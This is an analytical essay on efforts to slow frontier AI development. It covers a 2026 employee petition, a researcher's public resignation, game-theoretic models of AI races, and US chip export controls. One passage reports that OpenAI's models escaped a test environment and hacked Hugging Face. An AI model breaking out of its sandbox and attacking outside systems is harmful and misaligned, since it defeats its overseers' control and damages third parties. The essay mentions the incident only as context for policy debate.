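Four years after lc's post, many of the people it was aimed at did speak out, though few stopped work. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a petition warning that automated AI research might advance faster than people could understand or control, and that society might need the option to buy time. Because each company and country faced strong pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace" automated AI research.

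When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The software developer Willison later gave the total as 1,324. According to The Hill, an open letter from AI insiders in 2024 had only 13 signatories, six of them anonymous. They asked for the freedom to criticise their employers, which companies had more reason to resent.

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces estimates of how many employees had signed by the evening of 28 July:

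| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's headcounts for these companies may be too high. Fortune puts Anthropic's staff at more than 2,500, in which case as many as 22% may have signed. Many senior people also signed, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. This partly answers Holtman's objection, since some of these people decide what their companies build.

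Anthropic and OpenAI made signing easy for their employees by endorsing the petition, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not sign, but he said in an interview published the same day that the industry might have to slow its progress, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. Signing with an employer's approval is therefore weak evidence that someone would give up a job or a project. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the training of Anthropic's base models, signed and wrote that AI had greatly sped up his team's progress. He wanted the world to be able to slow down, but did not say that his team would do so first.

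Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, thought the text was too soft. He compared its opening, which says only that a good outcome is "not guaranteed", to engineers praising a bridge they thought might well collapse. thezvi agreed that the danger was greater than the text implied, but defended the compromise because stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. People could sign without deciding whether a slowdown was needed yet.

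The petition does avoid one weakness of lc's plan. If worried researchers resign one at a time, their less worried colleagues carry on without them. A slowdown that covers every company would restrain both groups, and nobody would have to give up influence by leaving first. Jeff Klingner, a Google engineer, commented that coordination becomes possible once people at different labs, and in China and the United States, can see that the others also want to slow down. Gao, who had argued with lc in 2022 and had since moved to OpenAI, signed too, writing that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. Shah also signed.

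It is hard to say how much outreach contributed to any of this. A week before the petition, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which runs a code-sharing site for developers. Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that this prompted new calls for restrictions. The incident gave researchers the kind of demonstration Akash had wanted, though nobody had staged it. Shah had predicted in 2022 that people would take the risk more seriously as advanced AI became more vivid to them and outreach continued, and both conditions were met.

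### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher who had signed the petition, resigned publicly on 8 September. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On the social media site X, he accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

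Coxon also put lc's question to his former colleagues. Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* reports that he asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind, and whether the belief that "it's happening anyway" was a reason to keep quiet. He thought many people at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but believed somebody less responsible would win if they held back.

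Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares he would have received two months later, though he kept his stake in OpenAI. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. In another interview extract, published in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said that pressure to race would force companies to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His resignation is therefore better evidence of what an insider feared than of misconduct he had witnessed.

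Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. But Hubinger stayed, and he can still work on the problem from inside, which is the usual reason for wanting careful people to remain. People who agree about the danger can evidently disagree about whether to quit, so even a perfect argument about risk would not produce the departures that lc wanted.

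The direct effect on Anthropic's progress was probably tiny. If each of its 2,500 or more employees contributed equally, losing one for a year would delay the company by at most three and a half hours. Losing an important pretraining researcher might slow it several times as much, until it hired a replacement. lc would have considered even a few hours' delay worthwhile, since billions of people would live through those hours, but alignment researchers could not do much in that time.

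The publicity may have mattered more. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with Coxon's concerns and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. The same week, according to Asianet Newsable, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might slow development, possibly together with other labs. OpenAI had already slowed some development and paused some internal training over safety concerns.

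It is unclear whether the petition or the resignation led to those steps. OpenAI had paused some testing because of the Hugging Face breach, and Altman said the day after the petition that he had already talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. The public support of so many employees may have made it easier for executives to propose a joint slowdown, but nobody has measured any resulting delay. Coxon was optimistic about agreements between American labs, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he thought that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities.

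## Whether a race makes slowing down impossible: Katja Grace's models

Scott Alexander's objection that criticism lets reckless companies get ahead comes from his 2022 Astral Codex Ten essay *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community*, which asks why people who fear AI don't treat AI companies the way environmentalists treat oil companies. He considered DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic the careful companies because people worried about advanced AI had helped found all three and still had influence there. He expected criticism of them to let companies like Facebook and Salesforce take the lead.

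Alexander asked, using invented dates, whether it would be better for OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044, or China in 2048. OpenAI would probably try whatever alignment methods existed by then, even if they took time and money. Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg had called warnings about extinction irresponsible.

Alexander's conclusion depends heavily on those dates. Suppose that in 2040, OpenAI's system would have a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe and Facebook's would have a 60% chance. The four-year delay would leave the risk unchanged if alignment research in the meantime cut Facebook's risk by a third. Alexander accepted that a longer delay could reverse his conclusion. If the real dates were 2030 and 2060, he wrote, alignment methods might improve so much that even sceptics would use them.

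Regulation of every American company would bind Facebook but not China. Alexander thought an agreement with China sounded very hard to reach, but when policy specialists asked him whether it was harder than solving alignment, he conceded the point. He has since played down the race. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he calls the contest between developers who care about alignment and those who don't "academic" for now, because nobody knows how to align advanced AI. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, he judges that safety measures would affect America's position so little that it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt. Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* (2026) opens with someone proposing a mutually enforceable pause with China, and an opponent objects that America can't pause unilaterally.

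### Three games

In a December 2022 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace answered the objection that a race makes slowing down impossible. She thought people had assumed an arms race without checking whether AI is one, so she wrote down the payoffs.

In Grace's model of an arms race, two players each decide whether to build weapons, at a cost of one unit. A player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth ten units. If both build, neither takes anything. Building is better whatever the other player does, since it yields 9 instead of 0 if the other doesn't build, and −1 instead of −10 if the other does. Yet both would be better off if neither built than if both did, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

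In her second game, the "suicide race", a player who builds still loses one unit, but if anyone builds, everyone also loses ten. If a rival builds, a player loses the ten units anyway and would lose one more by building too, so having a rival is no reason to build.

The third game lies between them. If anyone builds, there is a probability *p* that everything is destroyed, and otherwise the rules of the arms race apply. The payoffs follow in three steps:

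- A player who builds alone gains 10 with probability 1 − *p*, loses 10 with probability *p*, and pays 1. The expected payoff is 10(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 1 = 9 − 20*p*.
- If both build, neither can rob the other, so each expects −1 − 10*p*.
- A player who holds back while the other builds loses 10 either way, to the rival or to the disaster.

| Chance of destruction | Builds alone | Both build | Holds back against a builder | Neither builds |
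|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | 9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% (Grace's example) | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |
| 100% (suicide race) | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |

If the rival holds back, building is better when 9 − 20*p* is above 0, so when *p* is below 45%. If the rival builds, building is better when −1 − 10*p* is above −10, so when *p* is below 90%. Below 45%, building is best whatever the rival does, and above 90%, holding back is. Between the two, each player does best by matching the other. Grace's 50% case is in this range, so two outcomes are stable: both build and lose 6 each, or neither builds and both lose nothing.

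Which of the two they reach depends on trust. If a player thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*, holding back is the better choice when *q* is above 0.9/*p* − 1, where *p* is the risk of destruction. At a 50% risk, the player must be more than 80% sure that the rival will hold back. At a 60% risk the threshold falls to 50%, and at 75% it falls to 20%. Being able to check what the other side is doing matters most when the danger is moderate.

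Grace stresses that she made the numbers up. Her game treats extinction as no worse than losing to the rival, and changing that has a large effect. If extinction is a loss of 100 units and defeat is still a loss of 10, racing is always best only below a risk of about 8%, and the middle range runs from there to 90%. The upper limit stays at 90% because a player whose rival is building faces the same risk of extinction whether or not they build too, so building can only help them avoid defeat.

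That in turn assumes that two projects are no more dangerous than one. If each carries an independent risk, a player can make everyone safer by holding back even when the rival doesn't. With extinction at 100 units, holding back is the best choice in every case once each project's risk passes about 9%. The median machine-learning researcher in the survey Grace cites put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5% to 10%. With her original payoffs, a risk in that range leads to an arms race, but with these changes it is close to the level at which nobody should build.

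### Moves over time

Grace's players choose once, simultaneously, whereas AI companies can watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that continuously choose their speed, from a complete stop to top speed, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. A safety threshold rises at a constant fraction *g* of top speed as alignment research and institutions improve. Whenever the leading company's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may strike and permanently end both companies' profits. If the companies pause, this risk remains until the threshold catches up with the leader's capability.

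A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. In the simplest version, the disaster rate is constant above the threshold, and the results divide into the same three ranges as Grace's:

| Disaster rate | Stable behaviour |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent restraint by both |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)α | Either racing or keeping pace with safety |
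| Above (1 − *g*)α | Keeping pace with safety, but not unconditional racing |

With α = 2, β = 1 and safety advancing at half of top speed, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. They fall to 0.1 and 0.2 if safety advances at nine-tenths of top speed. Faster alignment research makes restraint easier to sustain, because a company that slows to its pace gives up less growth.

Secrecy has the opposite effect, because a company that can develop an AI model for months before its rival finds out can build a lasting lead before the rival responds. In the middle range, restraint may hold only if the rival finds out soon enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working within the companies, such as METR, could shorten the delay. The companies in their model care about a disaster only because it ends their profits, so managers who also cared about the people it harmed would find restraint more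 attractive. But the model also assumes that both companies know the true risk, which real companies do not.

People may also race when a calculation would favour stopping. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development over at least five rounds. Their appetite for risk did not fully explain the unsafe choices, which also depended on their own early moves, their opponent's moves, and the fear of falling behind. The experiment is only loosely comparable to a race that risks extinction, because an unsafe choice raised only the player's own risk of a setback. People might be more careful if their choices could also ruin their opponent, or less careful if someone else would share the harm.

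### When safety work helps the rival

Grace knew that friends who favoured racing had a better argument than the one in the simple game. Their argument was that even if unaligned AI would probably kill everyone, people might survive, and the winner of the race might then decide what the future looks like. The rival might have worse values, or might permanently impose a badly thought-out version of its values. With so much at stake, a small chance of a better winner could justify a race.

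She therefore built a spreadsheet model in which each player divides effort between capabilities and safety. The player who puts more effort into capabilities is more likely to build human-level AI first, with the probability following an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A player's total safety is its own safety work plus some fraction of the other's. The model assigns values to outcomes, with utopia the highest, depending on who wins and whether the AI is aligned. In a second version, the players choose a speed, and the amount of alignment work is taken as given.

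One of Grace's examples looks like it clearly favors racing. Unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and another 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts all its effort into capabilities. A player who does the same has a 50% chance of winning, while one who works only on safety has no chance. The rival would also handle a victory slightly worse, with a 5% chance of spoiling the outcome even if its AI is aligned. Half of any safety work carries over to the other player.

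In Grace's model, working only on safety is still the best choice. The player gives up any chance of winning but gets the rival halfway to full safety, and the player values a fairly safe victory by the rival more than an unsafe victory of their own.

Suppose, in a simplified version of her numbers, that utopia scores 1 and doom 0, that getting halfway to full safety means a 50% chance of alignment, and that the rival spoils 5% of good outcomes whether or not its AI is aligned. Working only on safety is then slightly better than racing, at about 0.88 against 0.84. Racing becomes better if less than about 18% of the safety work carries over, or if the rival would spoil more than 13% of good outcomes.

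Grace and Alexander disagree roughly over these two conditions. A careful company can accept losing to a rival that will use its safety research, but a rival that considers the whole subject irresponsible may ignore that research. A company that keeps its alignment methods secret also reduces the share that carries over. Grace concluded only that the right speed depends on many uncertain quantities, and that people's intuitions about races are a poor guide to it.

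### Four outcomes for two states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Most of the team are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium. Two also work at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it can be safe.

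A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and one whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If control is lost, both states lose *C*, which can be much greater than 1. If the winner raced, the probability of losing control is 15%, which Roussel and colleagues chose in light of expert surveys. The other variables are the gap in capability between the states and technological uncertainty, σ. A larger σ makes the result depend less on who is ahead or moves faster.

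Four situations can result. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" each will pause if it expects the other to. In "Subversion" the leader pauses, but the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races.

For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas reduce to a pair of conditions. A mutual pause is stable when

*C* ≥ *W*(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))/0.3 − 1,

and pausing is best even against a racing rival when

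*C* ≥ 0.85*W*(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)/0.3 − 1.

| Winner's advantage *W* | Uncertainty σ | Mutual pause is stable above | Pausing is always best above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* = 1.6 | *C* = 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* = 0.8 | *C* = 5.9 |

A greater fear of losing control, a smaller prize for winning and more uncertainty about the result all favour a pause. Between the two thresholds the states are in the Trust situation, where a state is much worse off if it wrongly trusts its rival to pause. In the first row of the table, a state that pauses alone loses to its equally capable rival 82% of the time.

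A clear lead in capability makes a pause harder for the laggard to accept but less dependent on trust. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states made the same choice, with *W* and σ as in the first row. If *C* is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Above 3.6, the only stable outcome is that both pause. For evenly matched states, *C* has to reach 8.9 before they can pause without trusting each other.

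Aditya Sinha, a policy specialist writing in The New Indian Express in September 2026, applied the four situations to American policy. He argued that talk like Donald Trump's "Whoever wins AI, wins" sets the winner's advantage to its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement. He also argued that a laggard stops racing when it fears catastrophe more, and that cutting off its chips won't make it stop. The formulas support his second point, but cutting off chips might still help the leader. If the leader's chance of winning rises from 88% to 98%, the laggard must fear catastrophe slightly more before it pauses, but its chance of overtaking a paused leader falls from 38% to 8%.

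In this model, a state that pauses can still win the race, and if it does, its superintelligence is perfectly safe. "Pausing" is therefore closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium. The assumption of perfect safety also makes restraint look better than it would if alignment might fail however long people worked on it.

Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of losing control is rising. They cite open letters, new government safety institutes, and polls, including one in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. Nearly all the opinion they cite is American, but their model depends on the other state being afraid too.

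### Coordination when people disagree about the risk

Grace thinks people wrongly picture coordination as a treaty that every party secretly wants to break. She notes that almost nobody eats sand, though no treaty forbids it, because people know it would be bad for them. If powerful AI would probably kill whoever built it, spreading good information might be enough to stop people building it. Custom can restrain people without much reasoning, as when people who like Victorian clothes don't wear them in the street because nobody else does. Governments might also pass similar laws separately, since none of them wants to lose power to machines.

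In a 2023 article for Time, Grace compared AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person is tempted to sprint because he thinks he would do it more carefully than Bob, who might otherwise go first.

The comparison with sand works only if everyone is very pessimistic. In Grace's third game, information alone is enough to stop everyone from building when every player puts the risk above 90%. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 30% and Bob puts it at 60%. Alice builds whatever Bob does. Bob would hold back if she did, but since she won't, he builds too. By their own estimates, Alice can expect to lose 4 units and Bob 7, though both would have had zero if neither had built. If Bob put the risk at 95%, he would hold back and Alice would build alone.

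The most optimistic player can therefore decide for everyone, and a larger field makes such a player more likely. If each of ten developers has an independent 5% chance of judging the risk low enough to build, there is a 40% chance that at least one does. Disagreement about the risk has a similar effect in the two-state model. If a state thinks racing gives the same boost in speed but carries only a 1% risk of catastrophe, it will stick to a mutual pause only if *C* is above 38. At a 15% risk, a *C* of 1.6 was enough.

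More information would help if Alice is optimistic because she hasn't seen Bob's evidence, but it would help less if she has different interests. Grace notes in Time that whether Meta beats Microsoft may matter little to most people but a lot to researchers and investors who want fame or money. In September 2026, Anthropic called for a slowdown, and within 48 hours the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had endorsed the call, according to The New Indian Express. A day later Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax". The incidents behind the call were public by then, so a lack of information seems unlikely to explain the whole disagreement.

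Norms and laws work better when players disagree about the danger, because they change what a player gains by building. Alice expects to gain 3 units if she builds alone. A penalty above 3, whether a fine or the loss of staff and customers, would make her hold back as long as Bob does, even if she still thinks he is too gloomy. If Bob builds, the penalty would have to exceed 6 to stop her. Stopping a developer who saw no danger would take a penalty above 9, even if Bob held back.

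A government can impose such penalties at home, but imposing them between countries is harder. Grace is encouraged by technologies such as human cloning, which very different societies have limited in similar ways. However, few leaders have claimed that the winner of a cloning race would win everything, so countries were presumably less tempted to break those limits than they would be with AI.

She also argues that if only the fear that China would carry on keeps the United States from slowing down, then China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect the United States to accept. The two governments wouldn't need to agree about the danger. In her game, each player gets 0 if neither builds and −1 − 10*p* if both build, so even players who see no risk would gain from an agreement they could enforce.

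But that assumes the two players would otherwise tie. Suppose one player has an 80% chance of beating the other if both build, and the winner takes the loser's ten units. Racing is worth 5 − 16*p* to the stronger player. That player would turn down even a perfectly enforceable agreement unless it thought the risk of destruction, *p*, was greater than about 31%.

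## Cutting off advanced chips: US export controls on China

The United States has tried to hold back Chinese AI without waiting for an agreement. In October 2022 its Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, and it has revised the rules many times since. These export controls are the largest real test of what happens when a government interrupts the supply of AI chips. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that issues the rules, says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy or make chips "critical for military advantage". The government never intended them to slow AI development in general, and they don't limit how many chips American companies can buy.

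### The chip supply chain

A designer, such as Nvidia in California or Huawei in China, lays out an AI chip's circuits using specialised software, most of it from American companies. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) then prints the circuits onto silicon wafers. Smaller transistors let a foundry fit more computing power into the same area, and the smallest ones require lithography machines that print with extreme ultraviolet light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes those machines.

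The foundry cuts each wafer into pieces called dies. The logic die does the calculations, but it sits idle when data arrives too slowly, so designers place it beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea make most of this memory. In the last stage, called packaging, a manufacturer mounts the logic and memory on a base with thousands of tiny connections. A single logic die can't be much larger than 850 square millimetres, so designers add computing power by joining several dies in one package. Nvidia's Blackwell chip has two large logic dies and eight stacks of memory, according to Epoch AI.

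A country that lacks any one of these inputs cannot make a competitive chip. Few leading foundries remain because factories cost so much, and the machines and memory come from just as few companies. Many of the tools in foreign foundries are American, and the US claims legal authority over some foreign products made with American technology. It can therefore stop a Taiwanese foundry from making certain chips for a Chinese customer. But it still needs its allies' help. ASML's best machines stay out of China partly because the Dutch government blocks their sale.

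Companies that break the rules can face large penalties. According to BIS's *News and Updates* (2026), the American toolmaker Applied Materials shipped equipment worth about $126 million to a blacklisted Chinese company through South Korea, and agreed to pay twice that amount, the legal maximum.

### What the rules restrict

The controls began with chips and tools going into China. They now also reach memory, and chips that Chinese companies use abroad.

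| Date | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for selling China advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on chips, which also cover Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| December 2024 | Controls on HBM, more tools and more foreign-made products |
| January 2025 | Caps on the computing power that most countries can buy (never enforced) |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the rules; lifted in July |
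| August 2025 | Foreign-owned factories in China lose the right to import American tools without a licence |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case approval for the much stronger H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to foreign data centres that rent substantial computing power to Chinese companies |

Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes the memory and equipment rule. The January 2025 caps on AI chip exports, reported in The Japan Times' *White House unveils new curbs on exporting Nvidia AI chips* (2025), came closest to a worldwide limit. They would have applied to most countries, though businesses could avoid them by meeting security and human rights standards. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce them.

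The rules haven't become steadily stricter. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*. To sell it in China, an exporter must show that the sale leaves enough production capacity for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent American laboratory has tested the product. The law firm Pillsbury adds that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those to American users.

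The November 2026 rule closes a gap in the earlier ones, which stopped Chinese companies from buying the best chips but let them rent the same chips in Malaysia. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre will give companies from China and other restricted countries more computing power than about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide. If the data centre won't name its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of smuggling. Shipments to American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter reports them.

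The rule exempts computing power used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos for an app, and officials could interpret that exemption broadly. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* points out that the rule also doesn't yet cover data centres in the United States, so a Chinese company could still rent chips in Virginia.

### What China makes, smuggles and rents

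The controls have mainly limited China's own chip production. Epoch AI compares Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia by converting each chip's computing power into the equivalent number of H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips in 2026 (estimate) | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100-equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |

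Huawei's output is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and even that depends on foreign parts. Only about 240,000 of its 1.5 million chips, or 16%, use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Half use slower memory, and the rest use HBM that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Its chips are also weaker because SMIC, the Chinese foundry that makes them, has no extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. SMIC can fit 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC can.

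China makes up part of the shortage by smuggling chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the number smuggled in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts the total for undetected cases, false allegations and chips that never arrived. This gives about 530,000 by the end of 2025. The second multiplies the number of known black-market sellers in China by the amount each probably sold, which gives about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000 (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's AI compute but only 3% of the world's.

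Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. US pressure can reduce some of this trade. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that after Washington threatened to restrict chip sales to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring export permits, and Chinese server imports from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

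Renting chips abroad is harder to detect because no chip crosses the Chinese border. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips supply a fifth of China's AI compute, but a third of the compute in clusters large enough to train frontier models.

Even with all these sources, China has a small share of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI traced chips through customs and production data and found that since 2022 about 10% of AI compute has gone to China, including chips China made itself, and 72% to the United States. The American share has kept rising, from 60–63% a year in 2022–2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, which uses the same data. Totals are much less certain. In April 2026, ChinaTalk's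 *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by two separate methods, but described the figure as reliable only to within a factor of ten.

### Efficiency and copying

Scarcity has also pushed Chinese companies to do more with each chip. When DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that rivalled the best American ones, it said training had cost $6 million, against tens of millions for its competitors. That sum covered only the final training run, not the research before it. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Chinese companies also run models more cheaply, for example by processing many requests together and by using different chips to read a prompt and to write the answer. Huawei has built a chip with slower memory for the reading stage, which depends less on memory speed, and saves its scarce high-bandwidth memory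 for the writing stage. It also links 384 chips into one system, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72.

Chinese developers' workarounds for the controls have limits. SemiAnalysis reports that DeepSeek's next model was late because the company used Huawei chips. Another Chinese developer, Zhipu, postponed a release in November 2026 after losing access to rented chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

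On dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier. On one index in November 2026, the leading public American model scored 65 and the leading Chinese one 47. Other measures show a smaller gap. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports that when people compared answers side by side in March 2026, the best American model was rated only 2.7% higher than the best Chinese one.

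The United States has about 16 times as much compute for training AI as China. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated that this advantage alone should put China about 13 months behind. The actual gap is about half that, which the institute attributes to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of exchanging more than 151 million messages with its Claude models in three months. Chinese officials reject such accusations.

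80,000 Hours compares the benefit of distillation to having four times as many chips. This follows if each doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings and is worth 13 months, so each doubling is worth three and a quarter months. Four times as many chips is two doublings, which make up the missing six and a half months.

### How much of the gap the controls explain

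China would have less compute than the United States even without export controls, because its companies have less money. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the five largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, compared with $102 billion for four large Chinese technology companies. Chan testified to a congressional committee that export controls and limited capital both constrain Chinese developers.

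The American companies spend 7.5 times as much, which would account for roughly nine and a half of the 13 months. The remaining factor of 2.1 in compute would account for about three and a half. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies. If that is right, higher prices explain much of the remaining factor.

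This division probably understates the effect of the controls, because companies can't spend money on chips that nobody is allowed to sell them. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned the applications without a decision. According to ChinaTalk, those chips would have matched all the compute that Chinese companies now rent abroad. At least these two companies had the money to buy far more chips.

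The Chinese government is also responsible for part of the shortage. The Institute for Progress reported that in 2025 Beijing banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip, ostensibly to promote domestic ones. When Washington approved the H200, Beijing told its AI companies to hold off on buying it. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) adds that Chinese industrial policy has distributed chips inefficiently. Beijing has evidently accepted some delay now for more independence later, though it might not have done so without the controls.

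The controls have their clearest effect on chip production. SMIC could not buy an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine even if it had more money, and Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own until after 2030.

### A longer lead, if anyone uses it

There is no sign that the controls have delayed the most capable AI, because they don't stop the American companies that build it. They may even have sped it up slightly. Amazon says it can't meet demand for computing power this year or next, so a chip that China cannot buy will probably go to an American customer. Scarcity has also led Chinese developers to find efficient methods, and since most of them release their best models for anyone to download, American companies can learn from those methods.

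The controls can let American developers slow down for longer without being overtaken. ChinaTalk estimated that by the end of 2028, the November 2026 rule would delay China's frontier compute by a little more than a month for every tenth of China's rented compute that officials stop. Stopping half would delay it by more than five months. The gap between American and Chinese models would probably grow by less, because Chinese companies could still copy or steal American models.

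Distillation might help Chinese companies less during an American slowdown than it does now, because it lets a developer approach the best existing model but helps little in going beyond it. A Chinese company that caught up with a paused American one would then have to advance mainly with its own compute. The United States might therefore be able to slow down for longer than the present gap of six and a half months without falling behind.

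Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for as large a lead as possible, to give democracies "the breathing room we need" to slow down. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian doubts that any lead would feel large enough. When people in Washington said that tighter controls would make the United States more comfortable with slowing down, Qian asked how large a lead would be enough, and none had a clear answer. Qian argues that their fear depends less on the measured gap than on selective evidence of Chinese strengths. People point out, for example, that China generates twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity cannot make up for missing chips.

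That is a serious problem for buying time through a lead. A government could address it by stating in advance how large a lead would make it slow down and how it would measure that lead. Until a government does this, it can also use any increase in its lead as a reason to keep going.

The US government has not treated its lead over China as precious. As the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's foreign sales. After China cut off exports of rare earth minerals and magnets, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States had to resume Nvidia sales to get them back. According to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026), Donald Trump suggested in November 2026 that Lutnick, to avoid a "blow up" with China, might have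 delayed restrictions on a company suspected of smuggling. A government that values export controls for the advantage they bring may trade them for something else it wants.

The controls also give China a reason to build its own supply, which it was already subsidising before 2022. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and Chinese memory makers are expanding. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but it expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030. The controls have not backfired as quickly as some critics feared, but the leverage they depend on will probably weaken in the 2030s. After that, a worldwide limit on advanced chips would need China's consent as a producer, perhaps under a treaty that tracks chips, as *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes.

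### A pause button for everyone's chips

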